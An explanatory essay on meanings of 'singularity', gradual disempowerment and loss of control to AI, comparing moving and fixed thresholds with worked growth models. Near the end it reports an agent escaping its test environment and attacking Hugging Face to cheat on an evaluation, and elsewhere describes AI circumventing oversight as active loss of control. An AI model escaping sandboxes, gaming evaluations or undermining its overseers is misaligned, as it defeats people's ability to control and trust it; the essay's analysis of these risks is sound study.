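# Gradual disempowerment and the claim that human understanding sets the threshold for AI dominance

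## What singularity, takeover and disempowerment mean

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or too deep for unaided humans to foresee or follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) credits the term to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who used it in 1983. He also notes a related use in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards some "essential singularity" in human history. The word now has several different meanings. A separate discussion is about whether people could lose control of their own affairs to AI, and whether they would lose it all at once or by degrees. Words such as "threshold" and "gradual" have different meanings in the two discussions.

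### Three meanings of "singularity"

The oldest of these ideas comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who called it an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Chalmers spells out the argument's key step. If people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Because people designed this first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

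The argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that intelligence is a single quantity by which different systems can be compared, and that nothing stops the explosion. Chalmers lists disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention among the things that might stop it. The argument doesn't depend on what people understand, because it compares systems by their ability to design, and the explosion would happen whether or not anyone could follow it.

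Good does discuss human understanding, but only in passing. He thought that building the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, or of human thought. He declined to predict how later machines would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In his best-known sentence, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Safety, on this view, depends on people understanding an explanation from something much cleverer than they are. Chalmers's quotation of the passage ends just before this condition.

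Vinge (1993) made human understanding central to the idea of the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded", meaning the expectations people use to reason from the present to the future. He thought science-fiction writers had met the problem early, because their careful extrapolations kept reaching a point beyond which they could not see. He expected the arrival of minds greater than human ones to create this limit, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

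Vinge distinguished minds that are only faster than ours from minds that are different in kind. A person with enough time could presumably retrace the thoughts of a human-like mind running a million times faster. To illustrate a difference in kind, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge wrote, there would merely be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". To him, technology outrunning people's ability to understand it was a different and lesser event.

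In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a period when technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. As evidence, he cited a long record of accelerating technological change. He estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every ten years, so a century of progress at the pace of the early 2000s would take only twenty-five years.

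This differs from a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. On the curve y = 1/x, y grows past every finite bound as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. An exponential curve such as y = 2^t has no such point, because it is finite at every date. Each decade multiplies it by the same factor, so any stretch of the curve looks like any other of the same length once the graph is rescaled. Kurzweil accepted that growth rates stay finite, and wrote that a rupture appears only from the viewpoint of "unenhanced biological humanity". In his view, people who merge with their machines would be able to keep up. His boundary therefore depends on the observer, and the writer Kevin Kelly later used this to criticise the whole idea.

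A true mathematical singularity needs a further assumption, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose the speed of computers doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI systems running on those computers do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

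After four years the number of doublings is infinite. Chalmers points out that this is physically impossible, but speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range before they reached a physical limit. He also shows that the speed and intelligence explosions are logically independent, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. He uses "singularity" only for Good's mechanism.

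The three accounts can even conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated a modest core claim in each from a stronger one, and argued that the core claims support one another while the strong ones tend to clash. Someone who extends today's computing trends to the year 2099 relies on smooth and predictable curves. The strong version of Vinge's view rules such forecasts out, on the ground that to know what a superhuman mind would do one must be at least as clever. Yudkowsky's illustration is Deep Blue, the chess computer: to know where it will move, a person has to play at its level. (A weak player can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win. Ignorance of the moves leaves room for knowledge of the result.)

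Human understanding plays no part in Good's mechanism. In Vinge's account, it fails once superhuman minds exist. In Kurzweil's, growth is smooth but looks like a break from the viewpoint of human understanding. None of the three treats the limits of understanding as the cause of the singularity. A writer who defines the boundary as the point where technology exceeds human comprehension is proposing something new, a threshold that moves whenever AI or human capacity changes.

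### Control, influence and understanding

People who write about losing control to AI seldom define control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions for one that policymakers could use and found no sufficient consensus. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) offer a general definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes winning the lottery, which nobody can do reliably, and the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does.

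On their account, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and revise goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The available means must be varied and strong enough to deal with whatever gets in the way, a property engineers call requisite variety. The people or machines who carry out parts of the task must have goals that agree well enough with the overall one.

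Influence is weaker. A person has influence over an outcome if her wishes or actions make some difference to it, even if she cannot count on getting what she wants. Understanding is a grasp of how something works that is good enough for a stated purpose, such as predicting, explaining, checking or steering it.

On an airliner, control, understanding and influence can belong to different people. The pilot can control the aircraft without knowing why the turbine blades survive the heat. An engineer who designed those blades may be on board as a passenger. He understands the engine far better than the pilot does but cannot steer the aircraft. The passenger beside him neither flies the aircraft nor understands it, but he has some influence. The crew may divert if he falls ill, and the airline flies the route only because people like him buy seats.

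The passenger will still be in Lisbon by evening, as he wanted. He is in control at that level, by Chin and colleagues' definition, for as long as the pilot's goals agree with his. Chin and colleagues insist on specifying who is in control and at what level. Most writing on the subject concerns control over the AI system itself, which corresponds to the cockpit. They care more about whether people can still reliably get what they need, such as food, and they point out that people could lose this through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything.

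They accept that, under their definition, people have been losing control in various ways since long before AI. The definition therefore needs further work to identify what is new about the present case. But it does reveal a gap in many arguments, which go from "we can no longer control this system" to "we can no longer control our future" without describing the steps between.

### Takeover and disempowerment

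In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems rapidly seize control against human wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual scenario as one in which a system with aims its makers did not intend acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception.

Kulveit and colleagues contrast this scenario with the possibility of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each. This can happen without anyone seizing power, much as a flight crew might hand one task after another to an autopilot, each time for a good reason, until no one on board could land the plane or change its destination. Kulveit and colleagues consider people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This is a demanding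 condition, because people who have lost control but still have considerable influence, as most passengers and voters do, would not meet it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment in the economy. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may even grow richer, but control less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks wealthy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Ordinary measures of prosperity could miss relative disempowerment altogether, though they would eventually show the absolute kind.

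It is clearest to use "disempowerment" for a condition that can result from either takeover or gradual replacement, though the word alone doesn't show which one a writer means. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose 2024 work Chin and colleagues discuss, uses it for the effects of a takeover, after which AI systems may dominate people, take away their power to get what they want, or leave them without a say in the future.

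The International AI Safety Report, a multi-government review of the science, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), loss of control is active when AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. It is passive when people delegate important decisions to AI because competitors do so, or because they trust it strongly. Oversight here means people monitoring a system with the evidence, time and authority to change what it does. The distinction depends on who acts, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) rightly treats speed as a separate matter. Active loss of control could take ten years if an AI system gradually undermined its overseers, while passive loss could take a week if a government handed its decisions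 to AI during a crisis.

### Where the line is, and how control goes

Two claims are often treated as one because both are described as "gradual." The first is that no sharp line divides the world before a singularity from the world after it. The second is that people will lose control to AI slowly, if they lose it at all.

A gradual process can still have a definite point at which control is lost. A founder who owns 60 percent of the votes in her company and sells a little of her holding every year will eventually lose her majority, and with it the power to win every vote alone. Some accounts of AI risk describe a similar process. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes an "accumulative" loss, in which threats and vulnerabilities build up until they reach a trigger point and control is lost. Kulveit and colleagues likewise describe a slow process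 with an effectively irreversible end, which implies a point after which people can no longer change the outcome, even if nobody notices it passing.

The opposite combination is just as coherent. Someone may hold that there is no single date when technology becomes incomprehensible, since that happens earlier for a casual user than for a specialist, and still fear that one AI system will seize the power grid over a weekend. Kurzweil comes close to this position, without the fear. He finds no break in the curve of technological progress but still expects extremely fast change. Vinge, by contrast, draws a real line at superhuman intelligence and thinks the transformation beyond it might come "in the blink of an eye".

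Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the other. A record of jobs passing to machines over decades would be evidence about the speed of the process, but not about whether a threshold lies ahead. If every generation found its successors' technology baffling, that would count against a fixed threshold without showing who ends up in control. Researchers also disagree about whether loss of control has a sharp boundary. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the early literature on AI safety framed it mainly as a threshold event, in which a capable system either remains under human control or does not. The paper itself treats loss of control as a matter of degree, varying in severity and over time.

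Late 2026 falls within the window Vinge gave for superhuman intelligence, and AI systems already do work in which a loss of control has practical consequences. Many run as agents, which carry out chains of actions on a user's behalf. Examples that Chin and colleagues collected in July 2026 include agents that accidentally shut down Amazon's cloud service while working on its code, disrupting communications around the world. They also include people using AI to attack critical infrastructure, and military decisions on the use of force that rely on AI recommendations. Meta's 2026 safety policy, which they cite, lists several capabilities that could enable a loss of control, including autonomous AI research and a model's awareness that someone is testing or monitoring it.

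## The view that the threshold moves with human understanding

If the singularity is the point where technology exceeds human comprehension, it doesn't occur at a fixed level of technological progress. It comes later for people who learn quickly, and it moves each time AI improves. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made the best arguments for this view, though he used them to deny that such a boundary exists.

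### Kelly's arguments against a fixed point

Kelly wrote *The Singularity Is Always Near* in 2006 for his website, The Technium, and reposted it in 2026 because he thought people still believed in the illusion it describes. He started from the charts of exponential growth in Ray Kurzweil's work. On ordinary axes, an exponential curve looks almost flat until it rises steeply near the right-hand edge. The apparent turning point comes from the vertical scale, which has to fit the latest and largest value and so shrinks everything older than a few doublings to almost nothing. Five doublings back, the curve is at 1/32 of its final height, or about 3 percent. Extending the chart by ten years flattens the old corner and produces a new one near the new edge.

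An observer at any date would therefore see a singularity just ahead. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin charting progress in 1800 and concluding that the singularity had arrived. He expected charts in the year 3006 to give the same impression, and called the singularity "a traveling mirage". *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's 2005 book, is open to this objection where it describes the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. An exponential curve has no knee, and when a trend becomes noticeable depends on who is looking. An engineer who tracks it on a logarithmic scale will notice it decades before a newspaper reader does.

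Kelly gave more weight to another argument, that a new level of organisation is visible only to those who have reached it. To a single neuron, the growth of a few neurons into a mind would look like a slow gathering of more neurons. He also told a story about cavemen around a fire, one of whom announces that they are all talking, while the others don't know what he means. The writer Esther Dyson offered him the more familiar example of a dreamer who doesn't know that she could wake up but afterwards understands what happened. Kelly still held this view in September 2026, when he told Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, that language had been a singularity and that people could recognise one only in retrospect.

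Kelly called the coming shift real and described it as a change in the rules of the game that faster progress would tend to hide. In his 2026 note, he allowed that the shift might already have happened and still seem imminent. His claim is about when people can recognise a transition, and he concluded from it that the singularity, as a point on a curve, is meaningless.

A 2008 post on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, drew a similar conclusion from everyday examples. The writer's fiancée had started medical school, and the writer could hardly follow the conversations there. The writer's grandfather could barely manage email, so from his viewpoint the writer was already living beyond a singularity. The writer added that nobody in 1975 could have predicted what the year 2000 would be like. Since people have faced such limits on what they can understand or predict since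 the industrial revolution, the writer saw no reason to single out one of them as "the" singularity.

These cases, together with Kelly's point about the charts, make a strong argument for a moving threshold. The grandfather has run into a real limit, which comes from the gap between what the technology does and what he knows, not from a sudden bend in the curve of computing power. That gap would shrink if he took a class and grow if the software got stranger. Two people can therefore disagree about whether technology has become incomprehensible and both be right, just as people of different heights can disagree about whether a shelf is out of reach.

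The same cases also show that such a limit may matter little. The writer and the grandfather still got on well and had plenty to talk about. Passing the limits of someone's understanding is very important only if something else depends on that understanding, such as the person's ability to keep control.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil conceded a good deal in his May 2006 *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". He said he had based his metaphor on a black hole's event horizon, the surface past which an outside observer cannot see, and never on the infinite density at its centre. He thought people can still reason about what lies beyond the singularity, although the depth of the change makes this difficult.

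He argued that smooth growth can still be dramatic. His example was the Arpanet, the network from which the internet grew. When it went from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later it went from 10 million to 80 million. Both increases were three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the later one changed ordinary life.

Kurzweil is right about the Arpanet, but his example supports a moving threshold better than it supports his own. Nothing in the curve separates the two periods of growth. They differ only in how the number of machines compares with the number of people in the world, since 70,000 new machines affect almost nobody and 70 million reach a large share of offices and homes. So the level at which growth becomes "transformative" depends on the size of the society around the technology. It doesn't depend on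 how well people understand the technology, because the internet would have transformed commerce even if every shopkeeper had known exactly how it worked.

They also disagreed about whether people are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. Kelly pointed out that a chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but cannot make a mind smarter than its own. He thought people were only assuming that they could do better. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees lack the hands and the brain size that technology requires, whereas people had already begun to model the brain. He expected them to work out the principles of its several hundred regions within about twenty years. Progress would go into "hyper drive" once people had mastered the methods of their own intelligence and could extend them.

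In this forecast, understanding the brain comes first and leads to AI capability. The twenty years are now up, and developers built the leading AI systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first finding out how the brain works. This shows that capability can advance before the understanding Kurzweil expected to produce it, which must be possible if the threshold moves with understanding. It doesn't show that understanding sets the threshold.

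The event horizon also suggests an answer to Kelly that Kurzweil did not give. According to general relativity, an astronaut who falls through the horizon of a sufficiently large black hole notices nothing special, but she can never get out. A boundary can therefore have an exact location even if the people crossing it can't perceive it. Kelly's argument about perception shows that people may miss a transition while it is happening, but it doesn't settle whether the transition includes a point of no return.

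### Altman's "gentle singularity"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, later used much the same picture of the curve to draw the opposite conclusion. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." "Takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Altman described technological progress as one smooth exponential curve that is always "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", so living through it would feel "impressive but manageable".

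He attributed this to habit. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. "Wonders become routine", he wrote, and then people treat them as the minimum. He also said that researchers were using AI to do AI research faster, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build better successors.

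Altman uses "event horizon" differently from Kurzweil. Fortune (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, a definition that does not involve any limit on foresight. Altman went on to forecast life after that point, expecting systems that produce novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and people who still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. The forecast for 2026 has held up. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the most advanced models were beginning to make original discoveries by that summer, and OpenAI said that its new model Astra had solved, or brought much closer to a solution, ten old problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Altman could forecast this well from inside the singularity, so he is not describing the failure of foresight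 that Vinge had in mind.

In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported the remark alongside a recent incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk agreed that the singularity had begun. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and spoke of standing in its "foothills".

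Altman's two statements are hard to reconcile. If progress is one smooth curve that always looks the same, no particular month can be "the moment". And if Kelly is right about perception, Altman could no more announce such a moment than Kelly's caveman could announce that everyone was talking.

Altman's critics say he has changed the meaning of "singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, say that in a singularity, machines repeatedly improve themselves and are more intelligent than humans. They argue that OpenAI's systems meet neither condition. A language model's internal settings, or weights, are fixed by the time anyone uses it, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. Making a better model requires another training run, which people start. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, raised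 a related objection. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

The charge is partly fair. Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for an intelligence explosion. A period in which wonders become routine is a much weaker standard, and the decades that brought electric light, aircraft and antibiotics would meet it. But the word never had one agreed meaning for Altman to depart from. In 2005 Kurzweil was already using it to mean a period. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman with Kurzweil, whose singularity supposedly involves an unmistakable break, but Kurzweil had already denied any such break in his reply to Kelly.

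Riemer and Peter's point about fixed weights is weaker than it looks, because a model could design its successor while its own weights never changed. Good's mechanism, and Chalmers's version of it, require each generation to build the next, so the relevant question is how much of the design work people still do. Axios found that in August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude was already helping to develop stronger AI systems and might soon take over almost all of that work. AI was therefore doing part of the work of building its successors, which falls short of Chalmers's definition but is a good deal more than Riemer and Peter allow.

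A bigger problem with Altman's usage is that it is hard to say what would count against it. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. An uneventful year wouldn't count against it either, because Altman expects the singularity to feel manageable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Altman's 2025 essay. He wrote that the world would look strange once a superintelligence was built, but not when people were only close to building one. The present should therefore look calm both in a gentle singularity and just before a violent one.

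Kelly's position has the reverse problem, because a singularity that always seems imminent will seem imminent whatever AI does. The moving-threshold view can avoid both problems only if its supporters say what they are comparing and how fast each is growing.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Kelly's argument about charts is correct for exponential curves, and a line of algebra shows why. Let *y*(*t*) = *A* × 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the time the quantity takes to double. Over an interval of length *s*, the curve grows by the factor

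*y*(*t* + *s*) / *y*(*t*) = 2^(*s*/*d*).

The date *t* no longer appears, so growth depends only on the length of the interval. It would be the same over equal intervals starting in 1800 and 2026.

A hyperbolic curve, *y* = *k*/(*T* − *t*), by contrast, grows without limit as *t* approaches *T*, so *T* is a special date on any choice of axes. The curve has the shape of 1/*x*, with the time left before *T* in place of *x*. When *D* years remain, the next doubling takes *D*/2 years, because that is how long the denominator takes to halve. The doubling after that takes *D*/4 years, then *D*/8, and all the doublings together take exactly *D* years. A hyperbolic quantity grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, rather than to its size as an exponential quantity does, so when it is twice as large it grows four times as fast.

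In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess, a critic of Kurzweil, interprets him as expecting technological progress to double in the fourteen years after 2000, double again in the next seven, and so on. These figures happen to fit a hyperbola. If every doubling took half as long as the one before, the total would be 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. The table compares this curve with an exponential that doubles every fourteen years, with both starting at 1.

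| Years after 2000 | Exponential, doubling every 14 years | Hyperbolic, 28/(28 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 24.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 27 | 3.8 | 28 |
| 28 | 4 | no value |

Bess regards the reasoning as absurd if taken literally, and argues that even ordinary exponential growth cannot last in practice. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so a real process that follows a hyperbola must depart from it before *T*, when it runs short of energy or chips or when experiments take too long. But something would still have to change by *T*, and human understanding would play no part in setting that date, so Kelly's argument doesn't apply to such a process. It also isn't obvious that AI progress is exponential. Altman calls it exponential, but he also imagines AI doing a decade of research in a year, or in a month. If that happened, doubling times would shrink, at least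 for a while.

This difference also helps with a technical dispute between Kelly and Kurzweil. Kurzweil's book plots milestones in the history of life and technology on two logarithmic axes, one for how long ago each milestone happened and the other for the time until the next one. The points lie close to a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present, and the result suggested that the singularity was happening now. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He was right, because the present is infinitely far along a logarithmic scale of years ago, so no line can reach it. He would extend a trend only on a chart with calendar time on an ordinary linear scale, and only if the technology behind it was not about to reach its limits.

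Kelly's claim that Franklin would have drawn the same chart in 1800 is doubtful too. If the gaps between milestones really had shrunk in proportion to the time left before 2000, which is a hyperbolic pattern, Franklin would have found the most recent gaps before 1800 levelling off at a fixed length, and his line would have bent. He would have got a straight line only if he had filled his list with recent events because he remembered them best, and people who draw such charts today may be doing the same. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made the more basic objection that Kurzweil's curve treats everything from the Cambrian explosion to modern gadgets as the same kind of thing. These weaknesses make the chart equally poor evidence for a singularity and for Kelly's claim that every age sees the same one.

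### When capability passes understanding

Even if growth is exponential throughout, and neither curve has a special point, two curves can still cross on a definite date. The following numbers are invented, purely for illustration. AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every year. Human understanding starts at 8, which puts it three doublings ahead, and doubles every *u* years. Capability catches up when

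2^*t* = 8 × 2^(*t*/*u*), which gives *t* = 3/(1 − 1/*u*).

| Human understanding | Capability passes it after |
|---|---|
| halves every 6 years | about 2.6 years |
| stays the same | 3 years |
| doubles every 3 years | 4.5 years |
| doubles every 1.5 years | 9 years |
| doubles every year | never |

Capability doubles every year. If understanding doubles every three years, it gains a third of a doubling a year, so its lead of three doublings shrinks by two-thirds of a doubling a year and is gone after four and a half years. If understanding halves every six years, it loses a sixth of a doubling a year, so its lead shrinks by seven-sixths of a doubling a year.

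In the three-year case, both quantities stand at about 22.6 when they cross. Neither curve bends there, so a chart of AI capability alone would show nothing unusual. Kelly's argument about charts misses the crossing because it covers only one curve at a time. Smooth progress and a moving threshold therefore don't guarantee that people will never reach it. The threshold stays ahead of AI indefinitely only if understanding keeps growing at least as fast as capability. When the two rates are close, small differences between them greatly change the time to the crossing. If understanding doubled every 1.1 years, the crossing would come after 33 years, compared with 9 years if it doubled every 1.5 years.

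People can also cross back over a threshold that depends only on how capability compares with understanding, provided that nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime. In the three-year case, capability is at 64 after six years and understanding is at 32. If people then found better methods and their understanding began to double every eight months, it would catch up with capability two years later, at 256.

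This view assumes that one scale can measure both AI capability and human understanding, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The Technology Liberation Front post objects to the idea that intelligence rises without limit along a single line, like an IQ score extended to 10,000. Riemer and Peter say there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing, since AI greatly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. Comparing AI capability with human understanding is even harder than comparing two kinds of intelligence, because capability is what a system can do, while understanding is what a person can grasp about it.

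The choice of scale can change the result. Suppose that levels of understanding can only be ranked. Then a scale that squares every score is as good as the original, since it keeps the same order. On the squared scale, understanding starts at 64 instead of 8 and doubles every 1.5 years instead of every 3. Capability now passes it after 18 years rather than 4.5, even though only the scale has changed.

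A supporter of the moving threshold can avoid this problem by comparing AI output with human checking on a particular task, using the same unit for both. In software, one could count how many lines of code AI systems write in a week and how many lines human reviewers can check properly in that week. There would then be a fact about when the first number overtakes the second. But each task would have its own threshold. People might lose the ability to check AI-written code years before they lose the ability to check AI-written contracts, or the other way round. A supporter who still wanted to speak of "the" threshold would need a reason to treat one task as more important than the rest.

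### Whose understanding counts

Altman wrote in 2025 that "most of us are pretty used to" living with AI. Mowshowitz thought this was false of people in general and doubtful even of Altman's readers, since he himself had not found time to learn everything the newest models could do. He suggested that people are used to AI mainly in the sense that they have found ways to ignore most of it. Surprise fades quickly whether or not people learn anything, so a threshold that depends on how strange AI feels will move much faster than one that depends on how well people understand it.

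If the general public's understanding sets the boundary, people crossed it long ago. The Technology Liberation Front post noted in 2008 that Google performed computations no human could reproduce or understand in any detail, and most people who searched the web had no idea how it ranked the results but got by anyway. By this standard, singularities are common and mostly harmless, which is why the post's author thought the concept silly.

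The threshold comes later if the standard is what specialists understand, but its position still depends on whether one means a single expert or all of them together. No engineer understands every part of a modern computer, but for each part there is someone who does, and they can consult one another. The post suggested that even this shared understanding might eventually fail, and that by 2050 the human race might collectively have no idea how software was running the world's supply chains with hardly any human input. The grandfather can ask his grandchild, but once experts as a group no longer understand a system, they can ask only that system or another AI. If the threshold means anything more than ordinary specialisation, it is best placed at the point where experts collectively lose this understanding.

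Institutions can fall behind even when they employ people who understand AI. Axios points out that companies have to redesign their work and governments have to build expertise, while AI capabilities change faster than institutions can evaluate them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology chief at Google, wrote that today's political, economic and legal institutions were not designed to absorb AI as fast as it is now developing. Suppose an agency needs eighteen months to evaluate a new system thoroughly, and capability doubles every year. When the agency finishes, the newest systems are about 2.8 times as capable as the one it has evaluated. That ratio stays constant because the agency's knowledge grows as fast as the technology does. However good its staff are, the newest systems are always past the boundary of what the agency understands. Hiring more experts would help only if they shortened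 the delay.

People who use AI to help them understand AI might keep up for much longer. In the worked example, their understanding could double every year because their tools do, in which case AI capability would never pass it. Mowshowitz offers chess as a warning, since teams of humans and computers could beat computers playing alone for only a short time before the humans stopped adding anything. But his example is about winning rather than understanding. A player who contributes nothing to the moves can still study them afterwards and learn why they were good. Human understanding can therefore keep growing after people stop contributing to the work, and only measurements of people's skill can show whether it does.

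It also matters what the aided person can do. If she counts as understanding a system whenever another AI's explanation satisfies her, her understanding rises automatically with the fluency of the explanations, and the threshold can never be crossed, by definition. The claim has content only if understanding requires that she can check the explanation herself, for instance by using it to predict what the system will do in a case she has not yet seen. Her own time and ability then limit how far she can keep up, even with excellent tools.

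Not everyone will have the tools or want them. Altman expects many people to keep living much as they do now, while some "plug in" through brain-computer interfaces. Kurzweil expected only people without such enhancements to experience a rupture. If they are right, the boundary would run between groups of people as well as between people and machines, and people without the interfaces would have to rely on people with them to learn what the machines were doing.

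## The view that a real threshold exists whatever people understand

Some writers think AI has thresholds that don't depend on human understanding, just as a pile of uranium can start a chain reaction whether or not anyone nearby knows any physics. On their view, the situation changes once AI systems can do certain things, such as improve themselves without help or defeat everyone who opposes them. Poor human understanding would make the danger worse but wouldn't change where the threshold lies.

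### Critical thresholds and take-off

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the uranium comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, after a hundred generations there are about 133 with a factor of 0.98 and more than 7,000 with a factor of 1.02. Adding uranium a little at a time raises the factor smoothly past 1, and nothing new happens inside any atom at that point.

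Yudkowsky and Soares call this a threshold effect, and they use it to answer people who find smooth trends in AI progress reassuring. Their other example is human evolution. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew slightly at each step, yet the result was a species that could go to the moon. None of those ancestors needed to understand what was happening. Nobody knows which change was crucial, or whether several abilities each had to become good enough, so nobody can say how close AI is to a similar threshold.

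The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than the one with uranium. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's remark that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being super-intelligent. Bengio thought that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity. Yudkowsky and Soares also report that OpenAI's language models grew from about 1.5 billion internal settings in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That is about five quadruplings in four years, so a fourfold increase in size cannot be enough by itself. They don't claim that it is, and they allow that AI might need a new design and another decade of research. Human evolution shows that small steps can add up to an enormous gap, but it gives little indication of where AI would meet one.

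### AI that improves AI

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the point at which AI systems can build smarter AI systems. Economists have worked out this threshold in some detail. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask by what percentage, *E*, the speed of further improvement changes when AI algorithms become 1 percent more efficient and the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. Further improvements are usually harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones, which lowers *E*. But better algorithms also make AI more capable, so it does more of the research, which raises *E*.

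If *E* is below 1, progress slows. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is above 1, growth accelerates without further help. When *E* is constant, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

| *E* | First doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
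| 1.2 | 1 year | 3 months |

When *E* is 1.2, all the doublings together would take less than eight years, so this curve is the type with a special date. The condition does not involve what people understand.

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, since even fully automated research could leave *E* below 1 if ideas became hard enough to find.

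Crossing the threshold could also be uneventful. If *E* were 1.01, the eleventh doubling would take about eleven months instead of a year, and the runaway would need about 145 years to complete. An observer could hardly tell this apart from an *E* of 0.99. Nuclear engineers cross a similar threshold on purpose when they raise a reactor's power, letting the multiplication factor rise slightly above 1 and then bringing it back. So the danger depends on how far above 1 the process goes and whether anyone can bring it down.

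Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from benchmark scores. They calculate that AI would reach the threshold if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues agree that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. Bengio, who had raised the possibility of a wall, co-wrote that paper.

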